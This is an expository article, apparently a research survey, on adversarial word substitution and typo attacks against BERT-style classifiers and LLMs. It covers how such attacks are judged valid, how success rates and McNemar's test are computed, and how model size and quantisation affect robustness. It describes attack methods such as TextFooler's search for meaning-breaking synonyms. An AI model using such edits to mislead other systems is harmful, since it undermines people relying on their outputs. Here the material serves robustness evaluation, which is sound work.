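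where q is the share of acceptable replacements and p(i) is the share of successful attacks that replace i words. With TextFooler's q of 0.24, an attack that replaces one word has a 24% chance of being valid. For two words the chance is 5.8%, and for three it is 1.4%. Across all lengths, they estimated that about 4% of TextFooler's successes were valid, slightly fewer for PWWS, under 2% for BERT-Attack and about 1% for BAE. By this estimate, 96% to 99% of the successful attacks did not preserve meaning.

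Nobody rated the complete altered texts, so the estimate depends on the formula, which treats replacements as independent. Hauser and colleagues think this makes it overstate the share of valid attacks, since several tolerable changes together may be worse than each one alone. But it could also understate that share. If a quarter of the texts received only good replacements and the rest only bad ones, a quarter of the attacks would be valid however many words they changed. The 96% to 99% range is better read as a sign that valid attacks were rare than as a precise count.

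Hauser and colleagues conclude that BERT is far more robust than attack papers suggest. When they tightened both of TextFooler's similarity filters, the attack's success rate fell to 7.5% on AG-News and 11.1% on Yelp reviews. These rates are also imperfect measures of BERT's weakness, because tight filters discard some good synonyms and keep some bad word forms, but they show that the original success rates depended heavily on loose filters.

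Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, entered a word-level attack in a competition where people checked a sample of the altered texts. The checkers judged that 7% kept their meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. Nearly all of these texts came from attacks on one model in a fact-checking task, where the attack's automatic similarity score was 0.84 out of 1. The attack did worse with the human checkers than any other entry, so the 7% is not typical, but the automatic score did not show how few texts had kept their meaning.

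Language models can judge more texts than people can. In *LBA* (2026), GPT-4o assessed film reviews altered by five attacks on BERT. The attacks scored 60.6% to 66.2% for keeping the meaning and 28.4% to 38.0% for fluency. But the altered wording may mislead the judge model too, marking a change of meaning that human readers would not see, so its verdicts need checking against human ones on at least part of the sample.

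These audits mostly used text written to fool BERT or similar models, but testers use the same attacks on newer models. Yu and colleagues, for example, ran TextFooler and BERT-Attack on LLaMA-2-7B. Changing the target model doesn't improve the lists of candidate substitutes. If the newer model is harder to fool, the attack will probably replace more words before it succeeds, which makes the text worse.

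### The case for the attacks

Yu and colleagues offer some evidence that their attacks don't change the right answer. They asked students to label 100 RTE examples as true or false, using only the passage provided. Accuracy was 88% on the unaltered text, 84% under TextBugger, 87% under TextFooler and 82% under BERT-Attack. The same attacks hurt the models' performance much more than the students'.

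The main text describes the 88% baseline as the model's accuracy, but the table's caption does not specify whose it is. If it is the model's, there is no human baseline, so the size of the drop in accuracy for human readers is unknown.

Even if the 88% came from the students, 100 examples are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval for BERT-Attack's 82% runs from about 73% to 88%. If we treat the two sets of answers as independent samples, the six-point difference is compatible with a true drop of anywhere from zero to about 16 points.

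A small drop in accuracy can also mean that a larger share of the texts have lost their meaning, because students who can't understand a true-or-false question will still guess correctly about half the time. Suppose a share f of the statements become meaningless and students still answer the rest with 88% accuracy. Overall accuracy then falls by f × (0.88 − 0.50), so a six-point drop would mean that about 16% of the statements had become meaningless.

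*PromptRobust* (2023) offers more evidence that the attacks preserve meaning. Five volunteers compared 100 altered prompts with the originals and found at least 85% acceptable. The researchers had adjusted each attack's settings to preserve meaning, so this result may not apply to the default settings. Hauser and colleagues suspect that people who compare two long texts that differ in a few words may call them similar without examining the changes.

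A larger study suggests that both sides are partly right. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, showed 378 adults original reviews and reviews altered by nine attacks. Participants correctly labelled the sentiment of 88.8% of the originals and 71.9% of the altered reviews. Accuracy was 85.9% for TextFooler, not significantly different from the originals, but 74.8% for PWWS and 71.1% for BERT-Attack. For two other attacks, accuracy was 55.4%, little better than guessing.

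People therefore usually labeled TextFooler's altered reviews correctly, even though Hauser and colleagues estimated that only about 4% of its successful attacks preserved meaning. Both results can hold because keeping the label requires much less than keeping the meaning. A review can become less enthusiastic, or praise something different, and still be positive overall. Similarly, a story about an election is still world news if "world" is replaced with "cosmos".

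If readers still give the original label after a substitution, a model that gives a different one has made an error, but the error may have nothing to do with synonyms. For example, changing "superb" to "adequate" weakens the evidence that a review is positive, so a model should become less confident. To show that a model fails when the same content appears in different words, the tester must check that the meaning stays the same as well as the label. This check is especially important for claims about parametric knowledge, because a model that can't answer a different question may still know the answer to the original one.

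### When a language model rewrites the text

Language models can avoid many of these errors because they use the whole sentence as context. *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (2023) proposed using them to supply replacements, and human judges and GPT-4 rated the results well above those of older attacks. But a fluent rewrite can still remove something the question depends on.

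Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, had Llama-3.3-70B replace words with synonyms in MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. They instructed the model to preserve specialist terms, but it changed some anyway. One question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others. The model changed the correct option, "Hierarchy of needs", to "Ladder of necessities". It also changed two wrong options, "Goal-setting" to "Objective-establishing" and "Expectancy-value" to "Anticipation-benefit".

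The rewritten question is harder for people too, because "hierarchy of needs" is the name of Maslow's theory. A student who remembered the name could find it in the original list, but in the new list would have to recognise a paraphrase that no textbook uses. A check of the label alone would not detect this, because the correct option is still the best answer.

Kostić and colleagues report no human check of the rewritten questions. Models may therefore lose some accuracy because the rewriting removed terminology, not because they handle ordinary synonyms poorly, though one example can't show how much. The rewriting model listed every word it changed, so the terminology would be easy to check.

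### A procedure for checking validity

The tester should draw a separate random sample of successful attacks for each attack and dataset, because validity varies so much between them. Including failed attacks, which don't count toward the success rate, would make the results look better than they are. If half the texts are valid, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points with a sample of 100 and about 5 points with 400.

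At least three people should label each text without seeing the original, the model's answer or the name of the attack. They should also label unaltered texts mixed in at random, because people mislabel some of those too. No one should see both versions of a text at this stage. In the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, participants mislabelled 28.1% of altered reviews and 11.2% of originals, so the attacks account for only about 17 percentage points. Labellers should be able to answer "can't tell", so that lucky guesses don't count as understanding.

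The same people, or a new group, can then compare the original and altered texts with the changes highlighted and say whether the meaning is the same. Test pairs with obvious answers will show whether they understand the task. Hauser and colleagues used "sofa" and "couch" as a pair that should pass and "good" and "bad" as one that should fail. In a trial run, many workers accepted "good" and "bad", apparently because both words fit the same sentences, so the researchers added an example and clearer instructions.

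A language model can help judge a larger sample if it is also blinded. *Q-FAKER* (2025) randomised the order of the texts and hid the names of the attacks from its model judge. But the judge only chose the better of two altered texts, and both could have been invalid. To measure validity, the judge should compare each altered text with its original.

Technical terms and names should stay unchanged in the main test, and a program should check that each one is still there. A prompt asking for them to be kept is not enough, as "Ladder of necessities" shows. Names need particular care because attacks often replace them. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) describes a change from "Congress" to "Senate" as subtle. The change is harmless if the task is to identify a story's topic, but it could make a factual statement false because the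 Senate is only one chamber of Congress. Alternative names, such as abbreviations or known aliases, can be studied in a separate test, with a specialist checking that they refer to the same thing.

Typos need a similar check when they produce another real word, because changing one letter can turn "the drug is not safe" into "the drug is now safe".

Suppose a model answers 800 questions correctly and an attack changes 400 of those answers, for an attack success rate of 50%. The tester checks 200 of the 400 altered questions and finds that 120, or 60%, are valid. This suggests that removing the invalid questions would leave about 240 successes, for a corrected success rate of 240/800, or 30%. Allowing for sampling error, the range is about 27% to 33%.

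The corrected rate may still underestimate the model's weakness to valid edits. The attack stopped when it found an invalid edit that worked, but it might have found a valid one if it had continued. The best remedy is to reject invalid edits during the search, though having people check every candidate would be slow. Random perturbations involve no search, so the tester can drop each invalid item and its original, then compare the model's accuracy on the remaining pairs.

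## Measuring the damage in current models

Once the altered texts have passed their checks, the tester runs the model on each original and its altered version and compares the answers. Suppose the tester puts one random typo into each of 1,000 questions and gets these invented results:

| | Altered version right | Altered version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 750 | 50 |
| Original wrong | 20 | 180 |

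The model answers 800 of the original questions correctly and 770 of the altered ones. The tester can report this as any of the following:

- drop in percentage points = 80% − 77% = 3 points
- attack success rate (ASR) = (80% − 77%) / 80% = 3.75%
- flip rate = (50 + 20) / 1,000 = 7%

The flip rate is the share of answers that switch between right and wrong. Here, 50 answers went from right to wrong and 20 went from wrong to right, so the flip rate counts all 70, while the drop in accuracy reflects only the net loss of 30. A stricter count would also include wrong answers that change to different wrong answers.

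ASR suits attacks that search for errors. These attacks skip questions the model already gets wrong, so no answer can improve, and ASR is exactly the share of right answers lost. ASR can mislead when perturbations are random, because wrong answers that become right offset some of the losses. In the example, the model lost 50 of its 800 right answers, or 6.25%, but the formula gives 3.75%.

### Two attack success rates worked through

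Accuracy under attack is clean accuracy × (1 − ASR), where ASR is the attack success rate. Two 2024 results from Yu and colleagues show how much the meaning of an ASR depends on the task. Both are for LLaMA-2-7B with eight randomly chosen demonstrations in the prompt.

On SST-2, a set of film reviews, clean accuracy was 92.66% and TextBugger had an ASR of 37.29%:

92.66% × (1 − 0.3729) = 58.1%

On RTE, the true-or-false task described earlier, clean accuracy was 73.04% and BERT-Attack had an ASR of 97.86%:

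73.04% × (1 − 0.9786) = 1.6%

TextBugger had an attack success rate (ASR) of 82.54% on RTE, and BERT-Attack had one of 68.40% on SST-2. These figures come from different attacks as well as different datasets, but RTE was more vulnerable than SST-2 under both attacks.

An accuracy of 1.6% is far below the 50% or so that a model would get on RTE if it couldn't understand the altered statements and guessed. The attack gets below that level because it keeps trying versions of a statement until one produces a wrong answer. If the model's answer to each version were an independent coin toss, six versions per statement would cut accuracy from 73.04% to 1.1% (73.04% × 0.5⁶). An ASR near 100% on a task with two labels therefore means that the attack could nearly always find a version that changed the answer, not that the model misunderstands nearly every altered statement.

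Many of the correct RTE answers may have been right only by chance, which presumably makes them easy to overturn. Suppose the model reliably classifies a share k of the statements and answers the rest at random. Its clean accuracy is then k + (1 − k)/2, so an accuracy of 73.04% implies that k is about 46%. Under that assumption, 37% of its right answers on RTE were correct by chance, compared with 8% on SST-2.

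As in the TextBugger experiments, the altered text did less harm to models other than the one originally attacked. Yu and colleagues altered RTE prompts by attacking one model, then tested them on others of similar size. The attack success rate (ASR) was only 15% to 40% for most attacks.

### Worst-case robustness and average stability

Two definitions precisely distinguish attacks from random perturbations. Let C(x) be the set of altered versions of an input x that the tester allows, such as every version with one typo.

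- Worst-case accuracy is the share of inputs that the model answers correctly in every version in C(x).
- Average accuracy is the share of versions that the model answers correctly, averaged over inputs, with common versions counting for more than rare ones.

Suppose there are 100 questions with 50 equally common versions each, and the model fails on exactly one version of every question. Its average accuracy is 98% and its worst-case accuracy is 0%.

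The formal statement of an attack in *PromptRobust*, a benchmark from 2023, expresses the worst case as a search for the most harmful change δ:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ in C

Here f is the model, y is the right answer and L is a loss that grows as the model's answer gets worse. A test with random typos estimates the average of L over C instead of its maximum.

Allowing more kinds of edit cannot raise worst-case accuracy, but it may raise average accuracy if the new edits are mild. Attack success rates are therefore not comparable between attacks with different limits on editing, even on the same model and dataset.

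### Is the drop more than chance?

A small drop after random changes may be an accident of which questions the tester used. McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar published in 1947, uses only the questions where the answer flipped. Let b be the number that went from right to wrong and c the number that went from wrong to right. If the alteration has no systematic effect, flips in the two directions should be about equally common. The test statistic is

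χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84 would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. In the example above, b is 50 and c is 20, so χ² is 900/70, or 12.9. A value that large would arise by chance about once in 3,000 times.

A second model might also fall from 800 right answers to 770, but with 165 answers going from right to wrong and 135 from wrong to right. Its χ² is 900/300, or 3.0, which is not significant. This model is much less stable, since 30% of its answers flip, but the evidence that typos make it worse overall is weaker. An unpaired test, which compares only the totals of 800 and 770, would give the same result for both models, with no significant drop.

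McNemar's test makes little sense for an attack that searches for edits that make the model fail. The search is run only on questions the model first answered correctly, so c, the number of answers that change from wrong to right, is always zero, and any attack that succeeds a few times will look significant.

### Synonyms in 23 models

In a February 2026 paper, Kostić and colleagues compared the effects of synonyms and changes to sentence structure. They tested 23 models released in 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with sizes from about 0.3 billion to 235 billion parameters. They included no examples in the prompts and set the temperature to zero. All the scores in the rest of this section also come from models released before 2026, so they may overstate the losses of newer models.

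Llama-3.3-70B replaced words with synonyms throughout each test item. In a separate version, it kept the words but changed the grammar, for example by turning an active sentence into a passive one. The table gives the average drop across the 23 models.

| Benchmark | Task | Drop with synonyms | Drop with changed grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Choose one of four answers to an academic question | 7.72 points of accuracy | 1.64 |
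| SQuAD | Copy the answer from a passage | 3.38 points of F1 | 2.72 |
| AMEGA | Write free answers about patient cases | 1.25 points out of 50 | 0.54 |

F1 measures how much the words in the model's answer overlap with those in the reference answer. On AMEGA, a language model grades each answer against criteria based on clinical guidelines. Dividing each drop by the average score on the original items makes the drops comparable across these different scales. By this measure, synonym substitution lowered the models' scores by about 11% on MMLU and about 4% on each of the other two benchmarks.

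The MMLU losses were similar across most models. Nineteen of the 23 models lost between 7.0 and 10.2 points, and the other four were small models with at most 4 billion parameters. GPT-5 mini fell from 80.0% to 70.7% and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 84.9% to 76.1%. Llama-3.3-70B, which had chosen the synonyms, fell from 80.4% to 71.1%. The similar losses could mean that all these models share a weakness, but they could also come from damaged questions, like the one with "Ladder of necessities", which would hurt every model that could answer the original.

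Kostić and colleagues applied McNemar's test to each model. On MMLU, the drop from synonyms was highly significant for 22 of the 23 models, partly because the benchmark has 15,858 questions. At that size, even Llama-3.2-1B's drop of 0.9 points was significant at the 0.001 level. On the 1,000 SQuAD questions, Qwen3-235B's score for exactly matching the reference answer fell by 2.1 points, which was not significant. On AMEGA, only nine of the 23 models had a significant loss from synonyms, so Kostić and colleagues' description of these losses as significant across nearly all models and tasks holds for MMLU and SQuAD but not for AMEGA.

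They conclude that the models depend more on surface patterns of words than on an abstract grasp of grammar. The same model produced both sets of rewrites, which supports this conclusion because machine rewriting in general can't explain why synonyms did so much more harm on MMLU. But the two kinds of rewrite were not equally drastic. In the published example about Maslow, the synonym version changes five words in the question and part or all of every answer option, while the grammar version only moves phrases around in the question. On SQuAD, where the rewriting model was told not to change the answer string in the passage, the two kinds of rewrite did similar harm. The gap between MMLU and SQuAD is also relevant to parametric knowledge, because only SQuAD gives the model a passage containing the answer.

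The synonyms changed the models' rankings less than their scores. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.98 between the original and altered MMLU rankings. It was 0.93 on SQuAD, where GPT-4.1 nano fell from 8th place to 12th, and 0.89 on AMEGA. Kostić and colleagues call leaderboards brittle on this evidence, which seems too strong for MMLU, where either ranking would lead to almost the same choice of model. On AMEGA, 12 of the 23 models started within four points of each other, so small changes in score could easily reorder them.

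### Typos that imitate human typing

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, introduced MulTypo, a program that imitates keyboard errors in 12 languages. The user sets a typo rate, such as one typo for every ten words, and the program then repeats these steps until it has made enough typos:

1. Choose a word at random, with a probability proportional to the square root of its length, because people make more typos in longer words.
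2. Choose a position in the word. The first letter is never chosen, and later letters are more likely than earlier ones.
3. Choose an error. Replacing a letter, deleting one and swapping two neighbours each have a probability of 28.25%, and adding a letter has a probability of 15.25%.
4. Halve that word's weight so that the typos spread through the text.

Replacements and additions use the key immediately to the left or right on that language's keyboard. Swaps involve only letters that a touch typist types with different hands. The program does not change numbers, whether written as digits or words, because doing so could change the right answer.

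In "I highly recommend it", the program skips the one-letter word and weights the others by the square roots of their lengths, which are 2.45, 3 and 1.41. "Recommend" therefore has a 3/6.86, or 44%, chance of getting the first typo. It might become "recommemd" through a neighbouring key or "recomemnd" through a swap.

To check that the typos looked realistic, Zhao and colleagues recruited at least 15 people per language. Each person judged 15 sentences from MulTypo and 15 from a simpler program that makes the same four kinds of error but ignores the keyboard layout. In English, people judged an average of 10.0 of the 15 MulTypo sentences natural, compared with 4.8 of the 15 from the simpler program. MulTypo scored significantly higher in every language except Arabic.

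The main experiment tested 18 open models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2 families, with 1 billion to 13 billion parameters. Each prompt included three demonstrations. Typos lowered scores least on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. With a typo in one word out of ten, the Qwen models' scores on this task barely changed, while their reading comprehension scores fell from just over 50% to about 45%. Scores fell more in school mathematics, where the models write out their working. At a typo rate of 40%, the Gemma models that had been trained to follow instructions fell from about 48% to 33%. This training raised scores on clean text but did not reduce the losses from typos.

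A later version of the paper adds harder problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Accuracy again generally fell as typos increased, but each language had only 60 problems, so a single problem changes accuracy by 1.7 percentage points.

Zhao and colleagues also varied the number of demonstrations from zero to five. More demonstrations sometimes raised accuracy but left the loss from typos nearly unchanged. The demonstrations were fixed and contained typos themselves, so the result doesn't show how clean, retrieved ones would affect that loss.

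Contrary to the paper's summary, English was not consistently the most robust language. At a 10% typo rate, the Qwen models' average score in English fell by 5.6% of its original value, a larger loss than in French, German, Russian or Arabic. Their largest loss was 17.5%, in Bengali. In English, the Gemma models' average rose by 2.0% and the OLMo models' fell by 3.0%. The averages also cover different tasks in different languages. The Greek figures, for instance, include no mathematics, which probably makes Greek look more robust than it is.

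The choice of typo program can matter as much as the number of typos. Zhao and colleagues gave one Gemma model with 4 billion parameters the same mathematics problems with typos from three sources:

| Source of typos | Accuracy at 10% | Accuracy at 40% | Accuracy at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MulTypo | 53.8% | 42.7% | 38.8% |
| Wikipedia edit histories | 53.3% | 36.2% | 16.4% |
| Program that ignores the keyboard | 46.9% | 26.0% | 12.0% |

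Across all five tasks and three typo rates, MulTypo was the mildest source of typos in 12 of 15 comparisons, so it may understate the harm of real errors. However, the Wikipedia collection is an imperfect standard because it includes some edits that replaced a word with one of a different meaning.

Typos in 40% or 70% of words are far more than ordinary carelessness would produce. *LANTERN* (Kodavali and Singh, 2026) alters up to half the words in a question, and one of its altered questions begins "Which ov thr following fallacies". The 10% results are more useful for predicting what happens with real users.

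Some writing systems allow errors that English doesn't. Korean groups its letters into syllable blocks, so hitting the wrong key can turn one valid syllable into another or break a block apart. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Lee and Lee, 2026) adds such errors to 35,030 Korean exam questions but leaves the answer options unaltered, which avoids one of the problems with the MMLU synonyms. With errors in a quarter of the syllables, accuracy fell by up to 10.0 points for EXAONE-3.5-7.8B, a Korean-English model, and up to 7.0 points for Qwen3-4B. Deleting spaces hardly affected the models, although it makes the text harder for people to read. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) applies similar tests to Japanese, including errors related to the software that converts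 typed sounds into characters.

### Do larger models lose more?

Kostić and colleagues found that larger models lost more points on MMLU when words were replaced with synonyms. The correlation between the logarithm of a model's size and its drop in score was 0.84. They conclude that larger models are less robust on this benchmark, but the correlation was negative on SQuAD (−0.47) and AMEGA (−0.67).

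The MMLU finding depends on measuring the loss in percentage points, because weak models score too low to lose many. Random guessing scores 25% on questions with four options. Llama-3.2-1B scored 25.7% on the original questions and lost 0.9 points on the altered ones, but this small loss isn't a sign of robustness because the model was already near chance. The smallest model, with 270 million parameters, scored 13.3% and improved slightly, which isn't a sign of robustness either.

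The next table gives the loss as a share of the original score and as a share of the part of that score above 25%.

| Model | Original score | Drop in points | Share of score lost | Share of above-chance score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 85.5% | 9.4 | 11.0% | 15.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 86.1% | 9.7 | 11.3% | 15.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.4% | 9.3 | 11.6% | 16.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.0% | 9.7 | 14.7% | 23.7% |
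| Llama-3.2-3B | 58.0% | 7.0 | 12.1% | 21.2% |

GPT-OSS-120b lost more points than Llama-3.2-3B but a smaller share of its score. The same pattern holds more widely. The scores of the 17 open models of known size reproduce the correlation of 0.84 between size and points lost. Leaving out the three models with about a billion parameters or fewer reduces it to 0.64. For the remaining 14, the correlation between size and the share of the above-chance score lost is −0.79, so larger models tended to lose a smaller share. Correcting for chance assumes that a model guesses evenly among the options when it doesn't know the answer, which is only roughly true. Even so, the correlation is weak evidence that size makes models fragile, because its direction depends on how the loss is measured.

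Questions without answer options avoid the guessing problem. Ayadi, Daróczi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models*, tested four Llama 3 models on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions that the model answers in its own words. They applied 15 kinds of random change, including typos, emojis, slang and words translated into other languages, but not synonym replacement. The table gives the average accuracy.

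| Model | No changes | 4 changes | 16 changes | Share lost with 4 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 33.8% | 19.2% | 7.8% | 43% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 54.9% | 38.4% | 18.9% | 30% |
| Llama-3-8B | 69.1% | 51.9% | 28.3% | 25% |
| Llama-3-70B | 72.8% | 70.6% | 50.3% | 3% |

With four changes, the 8B model lost 17.2 points and the 1B model lost 14.6, so comparing points would again make the 8B model look more fragile. As a share of the original score, however, the loss falls steadily with size. The 70B model held up especially well, starting only 3.7 points above the 8B model and finishing 18.7 points above it.

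In MulTypo, too, larger models usually lost less, with some exceptions. At a 10% typo rate, the small, medium and large Gemma models lost 9.9%, 5.7% and 3.7% of their scores, and the OLMo models lost 9.5%, 7.9% and 4.3%. But the medium Qwen model lost 8.2%, while the small and large ones both lost 5.7%. Lee and Lee also report that size did not protect models against Korean typos, because swapping letters within a syllable lowered the score of EXAONE's 7.8B model more than that of its 2.4B model. That comparison is in points, so it has the same weakness as the MMLU comparison.

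Searched attacks offer less evidence on whether larger models are more robust, because attacking a very large model takes a lot of computation. Yu and colleagues instead reused attacks found on smaller models. The attack success rate was on average 6% lower on LLaMA-2-70B than on LLaMA-2-13B. But Mixtral, a larger relative of Mistral-7B that sends each token to a few specialised parts of the network, was no more robust than the smaller model. Differences in training can also outweigh size. In the *PromptRobust* experiments of 2023, which attacked the instructions and not the test items, Flan-T5-large, with 0.8 billion parameters, lost 13% of its score, while Vicuna-13B lost 69%.

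### Quantised models

Many people run open models in quantised form, which saves memory by storing each weight with fewer bits. Ayadi and colleagues compared models in the usual 16-bit format with versions quantised to between 2 and 8 bits. Under the 15 kinds of change, 4-bit versions of Llama-3-8B stayed close to the original's accuracy. At 2 bits, models generally did much worse even on unaltered questions.

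Ayadi and colleagues also conclude that quantisation makes models more robust to natural changes in the input. They base this mainly on a different measure, how well a model's uncertainty separates its right answers from its wrong ones. A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. On unaltered questions, the 16-bit Llama-3-70B scored 0.503 and the 1B model scored 0.683, although the 70B model gave more than twice as many right answers. A quantised model can therefore improve on this measure without answering any more of the altered questions correctly.

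## Deciding whether parametric knowledge is at fault

Yu and colleagues give their explanation in one sentence and don't say how it would work. Written out in steps, it might go like this:

1. To answer, the model uses an association stored in its weights.
2. That association is tied to particular surface forms, meaning the exact strings that express a word, name or question.
3. The attack replaces a familiar surface form with a less familiar one.
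4. The new form doesn't trigger the association, so the model answers wrongly even though the knowledge is still in its weights.

There is a good case for this argument, because a model learns by predicting the next token and so learns Stan Coveleski's occupation from text that follows the tokens of his name. If nearly all of that text uses the standard spelling, the model will link a misspelling to his occupation much more weakly. This would also explain why changes found by search do more harm than random ones, since a search can find the forms with the weakest link to the right answer.

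The first two steps are doubtful because the task may not need a stored association, and any such association may not be closely tied to the wording. Nobody disputes that attacks change surface forms.

### One fact under several names

RedirectQA, the dataset behind the Coveleski example, tests whether a model's answers about a subject depend on which name the question uses. Nishida and colleagues took facts such as occupations and birthplaces from Wikidata, a public database, and alternative names from Wikipedia's redirects, which send a reader who looks up "NYT" to the article on The New York Times. Only the subject's name changes between versions of a question, while the fact and the right answer stay the same.

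The dataset has 14,672 facts and 15,888 pairings of a fact with an alternative name. The names fall into 33 categories, grouped into three broad types. A model is consistent on a pairing if it is right under both names or wrong under both.

| Type of name | Example | Pairings | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling variants | "J M Coetzee" for J. M. Coetzee | 4,928 | Highest |
| Typical errors | "Christian Ronaldo" for Cristiano Ronaldo | 2,884 | Usually in between |
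| Alternative names and abbreviations | "Jack Back" for David Guetta | 8,667 | Lowest |

Some names belong to more than one type. None of the 13 models was fully consistent, and larger models were usually more consistent than smaller ones from the same family. Initialisms such as "NYT" were especially hard. Long versions of names were easier, perhaps because they keep more of the familiar words. Rewording the rest of the question left these patterns mostly unchanged.

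A trial run with Pythia-12B indicates roughly how large the effect is. It compared 14,489 pairs of names, using questions from the PopQA dataset.

| | Right under the standard name | Wrong under the standard name |
|---|---|---|
| Right under the alternative name | 4,285 | 608 |
| Wrong under the alternative name | 2,821 | 6,775 |

Accuracy was 49.0% with standard names and 33.8% with alternative names. Changing the name made 40% of the right answers wrong (2,821 of 7,106) and corrected 8% of the wrong ones (608 answers). In those 608 cases, the model's parameters apparently contained the answer, but the standard name did not bring it out. For example, Pythia-12B answered that José García Castro played baseball, but correctly answered "soccer" when the question called him Pepillo II. Some of the corrected answers may be lucky, and soccer would be a reasonable guess.

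This is good evidence that a name can affect whether a model produces a fact, but weaker evidence about attacks, because the most harmful changes were unlike the ones attacks make. Someone could know that David Guetta is a DJ without knowing the separate fact that Jack Back is his pseudonym. The changes most like typos did less harm, and RedirectQA doesn't include synonyms for ordinary words.

Nishida and colleagues also used name frequency to test to what extent a model stores facts separately for each of a person's names. They counted how often the training text mentions the person under any name, and how often it uses the name in the question. If the model stored facts separately for each name, only the second count should matter.

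For Pythia-12B's answers under standard names, total mentions still correlated with accuracy after controlling for the frequency of the name itself (0.148), but the name's own frequency had almost no correlation after controlling for total mentions (−0.009). For alternative names, both total mentions (0.146) and the name's own frequency (0.064) correlated with accuracy. Training text that uses one name for a person therefore seems to help the model answer questions that use another, so the second step of the argument holds only in part. These correlations are small, and they cover only the 4,284 combinations of fact and name that a linking program could find in the training text.

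The wrong answers could also come from a failure to identify the person. When asked whether two names referred to the same thing, Pythia-12B scored 52.2%, where guessing scores 50%. But it also did little better than guessing on spelling variants, which seldom changed its answers to factual questions. So a model's answer to "are these the same person?" is a poor guide to whether it can use the name to answer questions about the person.

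Newer models are much better at recognising misspelled names, at least those of famous people. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) changed one character in the names of widely viewed public figures and asked three current models whom the names resembled. Claude Sonnet 5.5 matched 66.0% to the right person, GPT-5.6 Luna 79.2% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 95.3%.

A model may recognise a name without using what it knows about the person. In another experiment, the models had to label a person's occupation from a text that didn't mention it. GPT-5.6 Luna filled in the famous person's real occupation 17.0% of the time when the text used the exact name, but only about 1% of the time when the name was slightly different. This drop is as expected from the argument, but it isn't a failure, because the instructions said to use only the text and a slightly different name may belong to someone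 else.

### Facts stored but not recalled

Calderon and colleagues tested whether models can store facts that they fail to recall. Their benchmark, WikiProfile, has 2,150 facts from Wikipedia with ten questions about each. The model answers each question eight times, and the question's grade, g, is the share of gradable answers that are correct. They then define two terms:

- encoded: g > 0.5 on at least one of two prompts that reproduce the Wikipedia text leading up to the fact
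- known: g > 0.5 on all of four ordinary questions, which ask about the fact in both directions and in two phrasings each

For example, "Where did the band Oasis play its first gig?" is a direct question, and "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?" is its reverse.

Frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26% to 34% without thinking (working through the question before answering) and 11% to 12% with it. This supports the last step of the argument, because a model can evidently encode a fact and still not produce it when asked.

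The definitions make the gap look larger than it would for a single question. Suppose a model passes each encoding prompt 80% of the time and each ordinary question 90% of the time, all independently. It would count as encoding 96% of facts (1 − 0.2²) but knowing only 66% (0.9⁴), even though it does better on the ordinary questions. The definitions can't explain the whole gap, however. On direct questions alone, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, and on reverse questions, 74%.

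The failures were concentrated in questions about little-read pages and in reverse questions. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of facts from the least-read fifth of Wikipedia pages and 99.5% from the most-read fifth. Of the encoded facts, it directly recalled 63.3% from the least-read pages and 84.6% from the most-read. Reverse questions were harder than direct ones to answer from memory, but not in multiple-choice form. Seeing the right answer among the options seems to be enough for the model to recognise it.

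Phrasing, however, made no detectable difference. Calderon and colleagues compared questions close to Wikipedia's wording with natural rewordings, and none of their 104 statistical tests showed a significant effect. This is a problem for the argument, because synonym substitution is a change of phrasing.

The result isn't conclusive, because both phrasings were fluent and neither had been selected by a search for wording that causes errors. The tests also compared whole distributions of scores, so gains on some facts could have cancelled losses on others. Wikipedia's wording had no general advantage in these tests, but a model could still recall a particular fact more easily in one wording than another.

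If thinking reduces the damage from an attack, the attack may have blocked recall, but it may just as well have made the model misread the question. Thinking can help with recall. In models trained to reason, it recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that the model had encoded but didn't directly know, and at most about 20% of those it hadn't encoded. But thinking also gives the model a chance to notice a typo and correct it.

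### Attacks on tasks that need no stored facts

The attacks also succeed on tasks that require little parametric knowledge. Yu and colleagues report attack success rates of 35.5% to 71.2% across three attacks and three sets of reviews when demonstrations are chosen at random.

The other three datasets don't test recall either. In two of them, the model decides whether one text follows from another, and in the third, it identifies what kind of answer a question calls for. World knowledge may help with some items, but experiments on these six datasets can't show that a model failed to recall a fact it had stored.

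The argument still fails if word meanings count as stored knowledge. The model may link "wondrous" to praise less strongly than it links "superb", but then missing the stored association is the same event as misreading the word, so comparing answers can't distinguish them.

Yu and colleagues cite two earlier works for their claim, and neither gives it much support. One is *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), in which Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples". They studied image classifiers, searching for the smallest change to an image that would make the classifier choose a wrong label. Changes with an average size of about 0.06, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, reduced accuracy on handwritten digits to zero. Random noise of size 1 made the digits hard for people to read but still left accuracy at 51%.

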